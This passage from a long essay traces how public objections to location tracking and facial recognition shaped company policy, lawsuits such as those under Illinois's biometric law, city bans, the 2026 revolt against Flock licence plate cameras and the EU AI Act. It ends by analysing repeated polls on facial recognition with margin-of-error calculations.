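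Critics of these products mostly asked for better control over who could see their location. Few objected to friends knowing each other's locations, which is consistent with a norm that lets people share their location with those they choose. The companies could respond by explaining or adjusting the settings, and the protests against the two maps soon faded.

### Records that users had not chosen to make

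In April 2011 two researchers, Alasdair Allan and Pete Warden, showed that iPhones kept an unencrypted file that anyone with access could use to reconstruct months of the owner's movements. Apple said the file held the positions of nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi hotspots, which helped the phone find its location quickly. It said storing the data for so long was a bug, and two weeks after the discovery it released an update that kept it for less time.

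The protest against Girls Around Me was even shorter. The app combined public Foursquare check-ins with Facebook profiles to show users which women were nearby. After a journalist wrote about it in March 2012, Foursquare promptly cut off its access to the data and the developer withdrew the app. The women had chosen to check in, and many had left their profiles public, but they had not agreed to have this information combined and shown to strangers.

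In January 2018 a student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a map of exercise routes published by the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases. Strava had combined its users' routes without names, so the objection was to what many harmless-looking records could reveal together. Users could hardly have foreseen this when they recorded a run. The US Defense Department later restricted location tracking on devices in operational areas.

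Apple and Foursquare could each end a protest quickly because each controlled the practice people objected to. The trade in location data was harder to stop, since it involved many companies that most phone owners had never heard of. In 2018 Senator Ron Wyden and journalists revealed that US phone companies were passing customers' locations to intermediaries, through which law enforcement officers could look up where people were. The largest phone companies promised to end these arrangements, but brokers could still buy location data from apps.

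The US Supreme Court ruled on a closely related question that June in *Carpenter v. United States*. Investigators had obtained months of location records from a suspect's phone companies without a warrant. The government argued that he had no claim to privacy in information he had given to a business. The court rejected this argument five to four and held that police generally need a warrant for such records. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people need a phone to take part in modern life and that it logs their location automatically, so they do not "share" it in the normal sense of the word. The ruling did not settle whether agencies could buy similar data from a broker.

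### The revolt against Flock

Drivers have even less choice than phone owners. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells cameras that record the licence plate and other features of every passing vehicle. Police departments that install them can let one another search their records. Capelouto (2026), in *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops*, puts the network at more than 120,000 cameras. Agencies from 45 states had searched the records of ten cameras in one Utah county 5.1 million times, according to Elliott (2026), in *Americans are tearing down surveillance cameras. Why not at the airport?*.

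Cities had been ending their contracts with Flock in small numbers for years. Common Dreams reports that the campaign Ban Flock Cameras counted 82 terminated contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, almost half of them in the last five months of that period. Much of the objection at this stage was to immigration enforcement. In the summer of 2025 Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company had paused pilot projects with federal immigration and homeland security agencies, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*.

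Flock told Santa Cruz that it had switched off national searches for California agencies, stopped them from setting up direct sharing with agencies in other states, and added filters against immigration searches, but the city council still ended the contract (Fortune, 2026). By mid-July 2026, the ACLU had counted more than 55 localities that had dropped Flock within a year over access by immigration officials (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*).

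A second grievance became prominent in August 2026, when The Washington Post found about 50 cases in which police officers had allegedly misused licence plate readers, many of them to follow current or former partners. That month 90 cities and counties ended their contracts, four times as many as in July, according to a count by the campaign group Secure Justice in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The newspaper's report probably contributed, but councils were also under pressure from campaigners, who had planned a national week of action for 16 to 22 August, according to Security Management. Some people attacked the camera poles with saws. Langley replied that the vandals were committing a felony and that anyone with concerns should take them to the city council, which many people had already done, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash,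 people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

### What the company changed

Flock announced its main response on 13 August. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, describe four changes:

- Flock would cut the standard period for keeping data from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence in a case.
- Officers would have to enter a case code before each search. They could override this in an emergency, but the system would flag the override for review.
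- Every police customer would have to use a tool that detects abnormal searches and locks the user out until the department has reviewed them.
- Cities could choose the types of offence for which outside agencies may search their data, and so exclude immigration enforcement.

Langley said that many of these safeguards had been optional and would become mandatory by 1 January 2027. Police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees that week after the audit tool alerted the department to improper searches.

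The ACLU thought the shorter retention period could be "a step in the right direction" but considered the rest inadequate. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, pointed out that police departments could still decide how long to keep the data. Its lawyer Robert Frommer wanted judges, rather than police officers, to decide who could be searched for, a demand no audit tool would meet. In the similar dispute over Meta's glasses, the company offered controls to people who objected to the capability itself.

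### Why cities left

On 26 August, Democratic-leaning Tempe, Arizona, switched off its licence plate cameras and said it would not look for another supplier. Three hours later Cave Creek, a nearby Republican-leaning town, also ended its contract. Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, reports that Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse. The mayor agreed that the cameras had helped the police, but said "the risk of misuse is too great". Cave Creek mainly objected that outside agencies could search its data, so the town could not guarantee its residents' privacy.

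The national reaction also crossed party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation the same day, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised legislation. Within a week, the Republican governor of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and Florida's transport department banned all licence plate readers from state highways. El Paso and other Texas cities then cancelled their Flock contracts. Austin, Cambridge in Massachusetts and Eugene in Oregon had already dropped Flock, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

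Some places left Flock for reasons other than opposition to tracking. Los Angeles police declined to renew their contract in July mainly because of its terms on who owned the data, and they kept negotiating. An audit had also found that in two months the department investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The dispute in Plymouth began when the cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that the city cancelled, but a month later the company had not said when it would remove the hardware, so the police chief unplugged it.

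The cancellations continued into the autumn. Renton, Washington, ended its contract on 2 November, two years after installing 24 cameras, according to KIRO 7's *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract* (2026). On 16 November the San Diego council voted unanimously to end its contract. Several members had changed their positions around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

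*The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article republished by the local community group PANA, traces San Diego's dispute over surveillance cameras back a decade, to a $30 million plan for cameras in streetlights that the city dropped after public opposition. Dating the local norm from the first Flock camera would therefore miss the earlier part of the dispute.

### How large was the revolt?

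Campaign groups keep most of the tallies, and they count different things. DeFlock, which maps the cameras, had recorded just over 50 cancellations, suspensions and rejections for 2026 by mid-August. Secure Justice had counted 165 for the year by the end of August, and 214 since 2021. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspended contracts and those a city chose not to renew, and uses approximate dates. The sharp rise in August is more reliable than any of the totals because it comes from comparing Secure Justice's own monthly figures.

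The largest total, 214 departures in five years, is only about 4 percent of the more than 5,000 communities that Flock said in August used its products. The company also said that new city partnerships in 2026 outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one. Applied to Secure Justice's count of 165 losses, that ratio would imply about 1,650 new partnerships in eight months. Flock did not publish the number, and it may count losses more narrowly than campaigners do.

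The protest may have hurt Flock Safety's business. Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April 2026. Primack's *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026) reports that it cut its staff by 18 percent through voluntary departures in October, and announced on 2 December that it would lay off a further 28 percent. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) attributes the layoffs to slower growth than the company had expected, and notes that Flock did not cite misuse by officers as a reason. The company again promised a product to prevent abuse. By then the protest had lasted well over a year, far longer than those over the iPhone file or Girls Around Me.

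### Where two norms are too few

The Flock cases seem to support the idea that people reject tracking they did not choose, although the cameras had spread for years before most councils objected. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, told Rankin and Lauer that the backlash surprised him because the technology was not new and other companies also sell it. Residents may have disliked the cameras all along without knowing what they recorded, or they may have accepted them until they heard about stalking and immigration searches. Council votes don't show which is true, and polls on licence plate cameras are a better guide to what residents think.

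The distinction between chosen contacts and strangers also does not fit the cases that caused the most anger. Many of the officers accused of misuse were following wives, girlfriends or former partners, who might once have willingly shared their location with them. The victims had no way to find out about the tracking or stop it.

People don't treat all tracking by companies as illegitimate, either. By 2012, three-quarters of American smartphone owners were using their location to get directions and similar services, which normally means sharing it with an app or phone company. They got something useful in return and could close the app. People objected to the iPhone file and the brokers' sales because the data was kept after it had served its original purpose, or went to someone else.

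Government tracking doesn't always provoke anger either. Elliott contrasts the reaction to Flock with the calm at US airports, where travellers let the Transportation Security Administration photograph and compare their faces. This is a columnist's impression, and travellers may comply because objecting seems futile or risky. Still, the airport check happens in front of travellers, when they expect it, and they can in principle decline it, although senators from both parties complain that the agency does not make this clear. A driver who objects to a licence plate camera can only avoid the road or persuade the council to take the camera down.

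## How objections reached laws, courts and company policy

Americans who objected to face recognition in the early 2010s had no forum comparable to a city council, which can drop a camera contract with one vote. Privacy groups complained to the FTC about Facebook's Tag Suggestions in June 2011, but the agency took no action. According to EPIC's *In re Facebook and Facial Recognition* (2018), EPIC asked the FTC in 2012 for a moratorium on commercial face recognition until safeguards existed. In April 2018, EPIC and about a dozen allies complained to the agency about Facebook again.

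In 2014 the US Commerce Department began hosting talks on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that use face recognition. Roberts (2015) reported in *Who owns your face?* that nine public interest groups walked out after 16 months, saying that industry would not accept even basic limits. Hartzog and Selinger wrote in *It's time for an about-face on facial recognition* that concerns had until recently been "largely theoretical".

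Regulators in the EU and Canada moved faster than those in the United States. They had found Facebook's face tagging intrusive, and by 2015 the company was not offering it in either place. In the United States, the objections gained influence only when researchers, reporters, class-action lawyers and city politicians took them up.

### Demonstrations

Alessandro Acquisti, Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman ran three experiments, including the Carnegie Mellon one in which they identified nearly a third of the student volunteers. In another, they identified people who used pseudonyms on a dating site, according to beSpacific's *Faces of Facebook*. In the third, they inferred interests and Social Security numbers from strangers' faces.

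The software had only recently become good enough for this. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) reports that the best system failed to match two pictures of the same person 54 percent of the time in 1997 and 0.3 percent of the time in 2010, when set to wrongly accept one stranger in a thousand.

Acquisti presented the results of his facial recognition experiments to the Senate in July 2012, when Facebook's Robert Sherman told senators that the company's software could not search for strangers. That assurance was too narrow, because the experiments showed that outsiders could run the search themselves on photos that Facebook users had made public. Congress still did not pass a law.

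*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had more political effect, although it tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph rather than programs that identify people. Buolamwini and Gebru used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Error rates were as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

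Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, so these figures are not error rates for police searches. They did give civil rights groups a reason to join a debate that privacy groups had dominated. But companies could respond to complaints about errors by improving their software. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21 percent to 1.5 percent.

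In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the similarity threshold at its default of 80 percent, which it said was too low for police work. The objection was fair, but it also implied that police who used the default setting would get false matches.

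In 2024, two Harvard students used Meta's glasses to identify subway passengers, repeating Acquisti's campus experiment with consumer products. They published instructions for opting out of the search services they had used and kept their code private. Later critics of Meta's NameTag plan could cite the demonstration without having to explain it, but it did not lead to a law either.

### How the Illinois law works

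Illinois' biometric privacy law eventually cost Facebook $650 million. MultiState's *How Facial Recognition Regulation Previews AI Policy Battles* traces the law to a local supermarket, where a staff member at the ACLU of Illinois noticed that customers could pay with a fingerprint. Then Pay By Touch, a company that ran such a system, went bankrupt, and its customers did not know what would happen to their data. IPM Newsroom's *Court rulings supercharge Illinois’ strongest-in-nation biometric privacy law* reports that both chambers passed the bill unanimously in 2008, without floor debate.

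Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and then get a written release, before it collects their fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face geometry. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last dealings with the person, and it may not sell the data. Photographs are exempt, so someone can post a party picture without written consent, but a company that computes a faceprint from it may need consent from everyone in the picture.

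Any "aggrieved" person can sue. The law sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees. A single claim is hardly worth a lawyer's time, but a class action combines them:

1,000,000 people × $1,000 = $1 billion

Legislators wrote the law to regulate shops and employers. It does not apply to government agencies, including the police, or to contractors working for them.

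### Six and a half years on the shelf

The law took effect in October 2008, and the first class action came in April 2015. As late as December 2015, a federal court in Illinois knew of no earlier ruling interpreting the law, as Insler notes in *How to Ride the Litigation Rollercoaster*.

Legal Newsline's *Ill. facial recognition law leads to wave of class actions against Facebook* suggests that companies operating nationwide overlooked the Illinois law because no other state had one as strong. Few businesses were collecting faceprints in 2008, and when Facebook began to, its users could not see them. Lawyers also had little reason to sue under an untested statute when nobody knew whether a client who had lost no money could bring a case.

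Lawsuits under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act increased after a court approved the first class-action settlement in 2016, according to the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby that opposes the law. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a mother sued an amusement park for taking her son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in January 2019 that she did not have to show any further harm. Plaintiffs filed more than 2,000 suits under the act between 2018 and 2023.

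That number is a poor measure of public alarm about facial recognition, because most of the suits concerned verifying workers' identities and had little to do with strangers identifying people in the street. *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88 percent were disputes between workers and employers over biometric timekeeping, such as fingerprint clocks.

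### The suit against Facebook

Carlo Licata of Cook County sued Facebook on 1 April 2015, and two other Illinois residents brought similar claims. They alleged that Tag Suggestions had created "the world's largest privately held" database of its kind, according to Proskauer's *Facebook Files Motion to Dismiss Privacy Suit over Facial Recognition Technology* (2015). The claims seemed unlikely to succeed at the time. In June 2015, Roberts wrote that class actions over Facebook's unauthorised use of people's images had generally failed, and that state biometric laws "have not really been tested".

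Facebook argued that California law applied and that nobody had suffered a real injury, but it lost on both points. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that making a faceprint without consent invades a person's "private affairs and concrete interests". Hartzog's *BIPA* treats this ruling and *Rosenbach* as the Illinois law's main achievement, because American courts had long been sceptical of privacy claims without a financial loss.

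Facebook first offered $550 million. The judge refused, partly because the sum was far below the damages set by the statute and partly because the deal did not seem to require meaningful changes. He approved a revised settlement of $650 million in February 2021, in an order published as *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021). Facebook also agreed to switch face recognition off for everyone who had not opted in, and its product manager testified that the change would be global. Markey and the privacy groups had asked for that default nearly ten years before three users obtained it by suing under an Illinois statute about fingerprints.

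About 22 percent of the class in the Facebook settlement claimed a share, compared with the usual 4 to 9 percent, and only three of its millions of members objected. These figures may not reflect strong feeling, because the claim form took little effort and paid at least $345. On a behavioural economist's advice, the lawyers had also changed the form so that anyone leaving without a claim had to click to confirm that others would receive the money. Many people did learn from the settlement that Facebook had been computing faceprints, and the website explaining the settlement had more than six million visits.

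### What other companies did, and what Texas did

Companies that nobody had sued also limited what they offered in Illinois. Kugler's *From Identification to Identity Theft* (2019) reports that Google did not activate face recognition on its Nest security camera there, since the owner could hardly get consent from everyone who came to the door. Google also withheld an app feature that matched selfies to works of art, and Sony did not sell its robot dog in the state because the dog could tell family members apart. Ferrero (2025) confirms that firms have changed their practices solely to avoid liability under the law. Illinois residents might have wanted these products, so the withdrawals show the companies' legal exposure rather than their customers' views.

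Texas and Washington passed biometric laws in 2009 and 2017 but let only the state attorney general enforce them. By 2019 Kugler could find no enforcement action in either state. Texas brought its first, against Meta, in February 2022, thirteen years after passing its law and three months after Facebook announced it would shut down face recognition. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement with Meta* describes this as the largest settlement any single state had obtained. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to McKool Smith, a law firm that worked for the state.

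By the time of the deal there was no tagging feature left to change, so its terms on future activity may matter more. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Meta must notify the attorney general of any planned activity that may fall under the law, and that the two sides then have 60 days to resolve an objection. Face recognition in Meta's glasses would be an obvious example of such an activity.

### Clearview AI

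In January 2020 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times revealed that Clearview AI, a little-known company, had copied about three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other sites to build a search engine for faces. More than 600 police and security agencies had tried it. An officer could upload a photo of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to where they came from.

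Eric Schmidt had said in 2011 that Google was holding back this capability. Hill's article showed that what had been a prediction was now a product with customers, and that a company need not be large or well known to build such a database. Facebook and Google demanded that Clearview stop copying their pictures, with little effect.

The Illinois law had more effect. According to Hartzog, Clearview closed the accounts of all customers outside government in May 2020 to avoid an injunction and damages. The ACLU sued the company that month. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to deny most private businesses in the United States access to its database, and to deny Illinois police access for five years. Its lawyer said the deal would not require "any material change in the company's business model", according to The Record.

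Both sides could reasonably claim success. The settlement kept shops and individuals from using the database, but Clearview had already decided to concentrate on the police and kept selling to them elsewhere. In March 2025, a judge approved a later class settlement that gave the people whose faces Clearview had copied a 23 percent stake in the company, so they will receive more money if it does well.

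### City bans and the pauses of June 2020

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its agencies, including the police, from using face recognition when its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the ban on 14 May 2019. Somerville, Oakland, Boston and others followed, and in September 2020 Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

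San Francisco's ban had little immediate effect on the city, since its police were not using facial recognition at the time. It was also carelessly broad. The supervisors meant to forbid identification, but the ban also covered verification, including the face unlocking on employees' city-issued iPhones, and they had to amend it within months.

Company policy changed a year later, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely, and on 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law. The three companies had faced criticism since *Gender Shades* and the ACLU's test, but it took a national crisis over policing to make them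 all act within a week. Police forces could still buy the software from specialist suppliers such as NEC and Clearview.

Biometric Update's *Lovelace Institute calls for stiff regulation covering biometric data in US* cites Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who links this wave of rules to the campaign for criminal justice reform. That link would explain why the rules restricted the police, whom the Illinois law had exempted, and mostly left photo tagging alone.

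In February 2022 the US tax authority, the IRS, dropped a plan to require face recognition for online accounts after what Cybersecurity Law Report's *No End in Sight* (2022) calls an outcry. It then offered taxpayers a live video interview as an alternative. People who are willing to unlock a phone with their face may still object when a government agency gives them no other choice.

### Bans loosened or allowed to lapse

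By 2022 restrictions were also being undone. MultiState describes states as having moved towards broad bans on police use and then backtracked.

| Place | Restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| California | No face recognition in police body cameras, from 2020 | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, December 2020 | Council allowed searches for violent crimes, July 2022 |
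| Virginia | Local police needed the legislature's permission, from July 2021 | General permission with conditions, from July 2022 |
| Baltimore | Ban on most private use, 2021 | Expired on 31 December 2022 |

The New Orleans council changed course during a surge in murders, nineteen months after passing the ban. Baltimore's ordinance expired, as the law firm Hunton notes. An expiry date lets politicians act on a concern without committing themselves, and a restriction can then end without anyone having to argue against it.

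Some police forces also worked around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited. In 2025 it found that New Orleans police had received live alerts for two years from a private network of face recognition cameras, although the city's revised ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

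Illinois also weakened its biometric privacy law, but only the penalties. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled, 4 to 3, that the burger chain White Castle had broken the law each time an employee scanned a finger without proper consent. A worker who scanned twice a day for 250 days would have 500 claims, worth at least $500,000. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion in total.

The court invited the legislature to reconsider. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, in force since August 2024, that worker can recover only once, so the minimum falls to $1,000. The act also lets people consent with an electronic signature. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Companies must still ask first. Mondaq's *From Timeclocks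 to AI Notetakers* describes lawyers turning from fingerprint clocks to AI software.

### Airports, British streets and immigration officers

The US government meanwhile expanded its own use of facial recognition. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had face checks at more than 80 US airports by 2024 and planned to expand them to over 400. Travellers can decline these checks, but a federal rule that took effect in December 2025 allows border officers to photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the country. A bipartisan group of senators has tried since 2023 to limit the TSA programme but has not yet succeeded.

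British police moved from testing live face recognition to using it routinely. The technology compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, so most of the people it scans are not suspected of anything. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not object to the technology itself, and the force resumed using it under new policies.

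That case shows that a successful legal challenge can help a practice spread by clarifying which rules the police need to write. Forces in England and Wales scanned almost 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to an investigation by The Guardian and Liberty Investigates. In August 2025 the government announced ten new camera vans for seven forces. In January 2026, a month after opening a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, it said it would increase the number of vans to 50.

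The news site 404 Media reported in June 2025 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its officers a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies a person from a picture taken in the street. According to an internal document the site later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

This is close to what Franken described in 2012, with a government officer holding the phone. The Illinois law exempts public agencies and cities do not control federal officers, so neither that law nor a city ban can stop it. Campaigners had won mainly against companies and local police.

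### Exceptions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union wrote both a prohibition and its exceptions into one law. The AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, forbids anyone to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or from security cameras, which is a fair description of Clearview's method. It also forbids the police to use live face recognition in public places, except for three purposes:

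- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- locating suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law, which may be stricter. These rules have applied since 2 February 2025.

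The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live face recognition. National governments wanted their police to be able to use it in some cases, and the two sides agreed on the exceptions that December. The Act is more permissive about searches of recorded footage, although these can identify the same demonstrators a day later.

Supporters of the compromise could argue that a narrow permission that required a judge's approval would last longer than a ban that politicians abandon after the next attack. Opponents feared that once cameras and watchlists existed, governments would stretch the exceptions. They soon had an example in Hungary, where parliament banned Pride marches in March 2025 and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify people who attended, even though attending was only a minor offence.

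### Whose opinion did the laws follow?

In Illinois, the law came before public opinion, at least on facial recognition, although the legislators who passed it in 2008 believed they were following opinion. They wrote into the statute that "an overwhelming majority" of the public was "weary" (probably meaning "wary") of biometrics linked to finances, but cited no survey. The vote was unanimous and there was no debate, which suggests that few people were paying attention.

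Organised groups were behind much of what happened next. The ACLU helped to design the Illinois law, sued Clearview and campaigned for the city bans. Business groups opposed these efforts. In 2016 the Illinois senator who had sponsored the original law introduced a bill to exempt online photos retroactively, which would have ended the suit against Facebook. The bill failed, and the ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* lists later attempts to weaken the law. Most residents probably knew nothing of this dispute until the settlement cheques of $397 each arrived in 2022.

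Voters rarely had a direct say. In November 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, approved a stronger ban on face recognition by city officials. In March 2024, San Franciscans approved a measure that lets the police try out new surveillance technology for a year before the city's supervisors agree on a policy for it. That measure also covered car chases and drones, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of face recognition specifically. Both results fit the public mood at the time, which was critical of policing in 2020 and worried about crime in 2024.

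New Orleans restricted police use of face recognition in December 2020 and loosened the restrictions in July 2022. Politicians were more likely responding to protests, crime figures and lobbying than simply following public opinion, which would have had to swing back in favour of police use between those dates. Many people probably had no firm view of the technology. Testing this explanation requires surveys that asked the same question before and after 2020.

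## Surveys that ask the same question over many years

Pollsters have seldom repeated a question about facial recognition, and when they have, the surveys have been far apart. No national series has figures for both 2020 and 2022, the years in which New Orleans changed its rules. The nearest, from the American polling company Morning Consult, has figures for 2018, 2019 and 2025. An older series from the Harris Poll ends in 2004.

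### Scanning crowds for terrorists, 2001 to 2013

Harris began asking about facial recognition eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Interviewers telephoned about a thousand adults and read out ten powers that the police might use against suspected terrorists, warning that these "would also affect our civil liberties". One was facial recognition "to scan for suspected terrorists at various locations and public events". Corning and Singer give the results of all four waves of the survey in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008).

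| Interview dates | Adults interviewed | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 19–24 September 2001 | 1,012 | 86% |
| 13–19 March 2002 | 1,017 | 81% |
| 12–16 February 2003 | 1,010 | 77% |
| 9–16 February 2004 | 1,020 | 80% |

Opposition to using facial recognition to look for terrorists rose from 11 percent in 2001 to 20 percent in 2003, according to a Harris press release that McCullagh (2003) forwarded to his mailing list under the title *Americans nervous about Fed surveillance, want it anwyay*. Surprisingly few respondents were unsure, no more than 3 percent in any wave, although even in 2006 only 29 percent of Americans said in another poll that they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about face and body recognition. Many respondents were probably giving their opinion of the hunt for terrorists more than of the software.

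Support for the other powers fell too. Between September 2001 and February 2004 it dropped by 13 points for undercover operations and by 17 points for monitoring bank and credit card transactions, compared with 6 points for face recognition. In 2003 Harris attributed the declines to the fading horror of the attacks. The 6-point drop is poor evidence that people had developed doubts about face recognition in particular.

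Harris dropped the face recognition question after February 2004 but kept asking about some of the other powers until July 2006, and opinion on those changed considerably. Support for more cameras in public places rose from 59 percent in June 2005 to 70 percent in July 2006, which Corning and Singer attribute to the use of camera footage to identify the London Underground bombers. Support for face recognition may have risen for the same reason, but Harris was no longer asking about it.

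The next comparable figure comes from a CNN/Time/ORC poll taken shortly after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Biometric Update's *Americans mostly in favor of facial recognition at public events* reports that the poll found 79 percent in favour. The pollsters appear to have reused Harris's questions. They reported 59 percent opposition to phone and email monitoring, up 13 points since 2006, which matches the 46 percent in Harris's July 2006 poll (LawFuel 2006). The CNN poll also followed an attack. If attacks raise support temporarily, underlying support may have fallen somewhat since 2004 despite the 79 percent result.

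### Support in general, 2018 to 2025

Morning Consult asks whether people support the use of facial recognition software, without naming a purpose. Sabin (2018), in *64% of Adults OK With Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Software*, reported that 47 percent of 2,201 adults supported it in August 2018 and 23 percent opposed it. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) compares support among registered voters in two later surveys, 42 percent of about 2,000 in June 2019 and 48 percent of 2,202 at the end of August 2025.

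With the 2018 figure included, this looks more like a dip followed by a recovery than the growing comfort Morning Consult describes. The 2018 poll covered all adults, which may explain some of the difference, but the company reported a fall at the time in *Voter Support for Facial Recognition Technology Slips Amid Debates Over Its Use* (2019). The 2018 poll came a month after the ACLU published its test of Amazon's software on members of Congress, and the 2019 poll came a month after San Francisco's ban. Critical news coverage between the two polls may have lowered support, though three polls are not enough to establish that.

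Approval of police use barely changed over the same ten months, from 64 percent of adults to 63 percent of voters. People seem to have firmer views about specific uses of facial recognition than about the technology as a whole. Thirty percent of the 2018 sample neither supported nor opposed the technology in general, so much of the later change in general support could come from people who had no opinion before.

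In 2025, 41 percent of voters thought that personal information captured by facial recognition was not secure, a share Morning Consult describes as significantly lower than in 2019. Another 44 percent thought it was secure, but the sample is too small to tell which group is larger.

Trends inferred from polls that ask different questions can be misleading. Route Fifty's *More than Half of Americans Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial Recognition* (2019) described a year-long "upward trend" in Americans' comfort, but it relied on three polls that asked different questions: a Brookings Institution survey in which half of respondents wanted limits on police use, a Center for Data Innovation survey in which 59 percent supported the technology if it worked properly, and a poll on trust in the police. During roughly the same months, the share of respondents expressing general support in Morning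 Consult's polling fell.

### Separating movement from chance

Two polls of a thousand people will usually give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that a share p₁ of n₁ people favour something in one poll and a share p₂ of n₂ people favour it in the next. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For the first and last Harris waves this gives:

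1.96 × √( 0.86 × 0.14/1,012 + 0.80 × 0.20/1,020 ) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

If opinion had stayed the same, two such polls would differ by more than about 3.3 points only one time in twenty. Support fell by 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Pollsters normally publish the margin of error for a single poll, which is too small for comparing two polls because both have sampling error. Morning Consult's published margin of 2 points becomes 3 for a comparison between two of its polls.

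The same calculation works for every interval. For CNN's poll it assumes a sample of 1,000, a common size for a national telephone poll.

| Series and interval | Change in support | Margin of error | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, September 2001 to March 2002 | −5 | 3.2 | −10.4 |
| Harris, March 2002 to February 2003 | −4 | 3.5 | −4.4 |
| Harris, February 2003 to February 2004 | +3 | 3.6 | +3.0 |
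| Harris, September 2001 to February 2004 | −6 | 3.3 | −2.5 |
| Harris to CNN, February 2004 to spring 2013 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Morning Consult, August 2018 to June 2019 | −5 | 3.0 | −6.2 |
| Morning Consult, June 2019 to August 2025 | +6 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Morning Consult, August 2018 to August 2025 | +1 | 2.9 | +0.1 |

The fall in the first six months after the attacks was almost certainly real. The next fall barely exceeds its margin of error, and because Harris rounded its percentages, the unrounded difference could be within that margin. The rise in 2004 could easily be due to chance. Support seems to have dropped soon after the attacks and then stayed near 80 percent in the few polls that measured it.

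Yearly rates need care for the same reason. Support fell by 7 points between 2001 and 2013, but nearly all of the loss came in the first year and a half, so the average of 0.6 points a year does not reflect a slow, steady decline.

The fall in Morning Consult's series and the later rise are both unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 2018 and 2025 could be. Support appears to grow by a point a year if the series starts in 2019, but shows no change if it starts ten months earlier.

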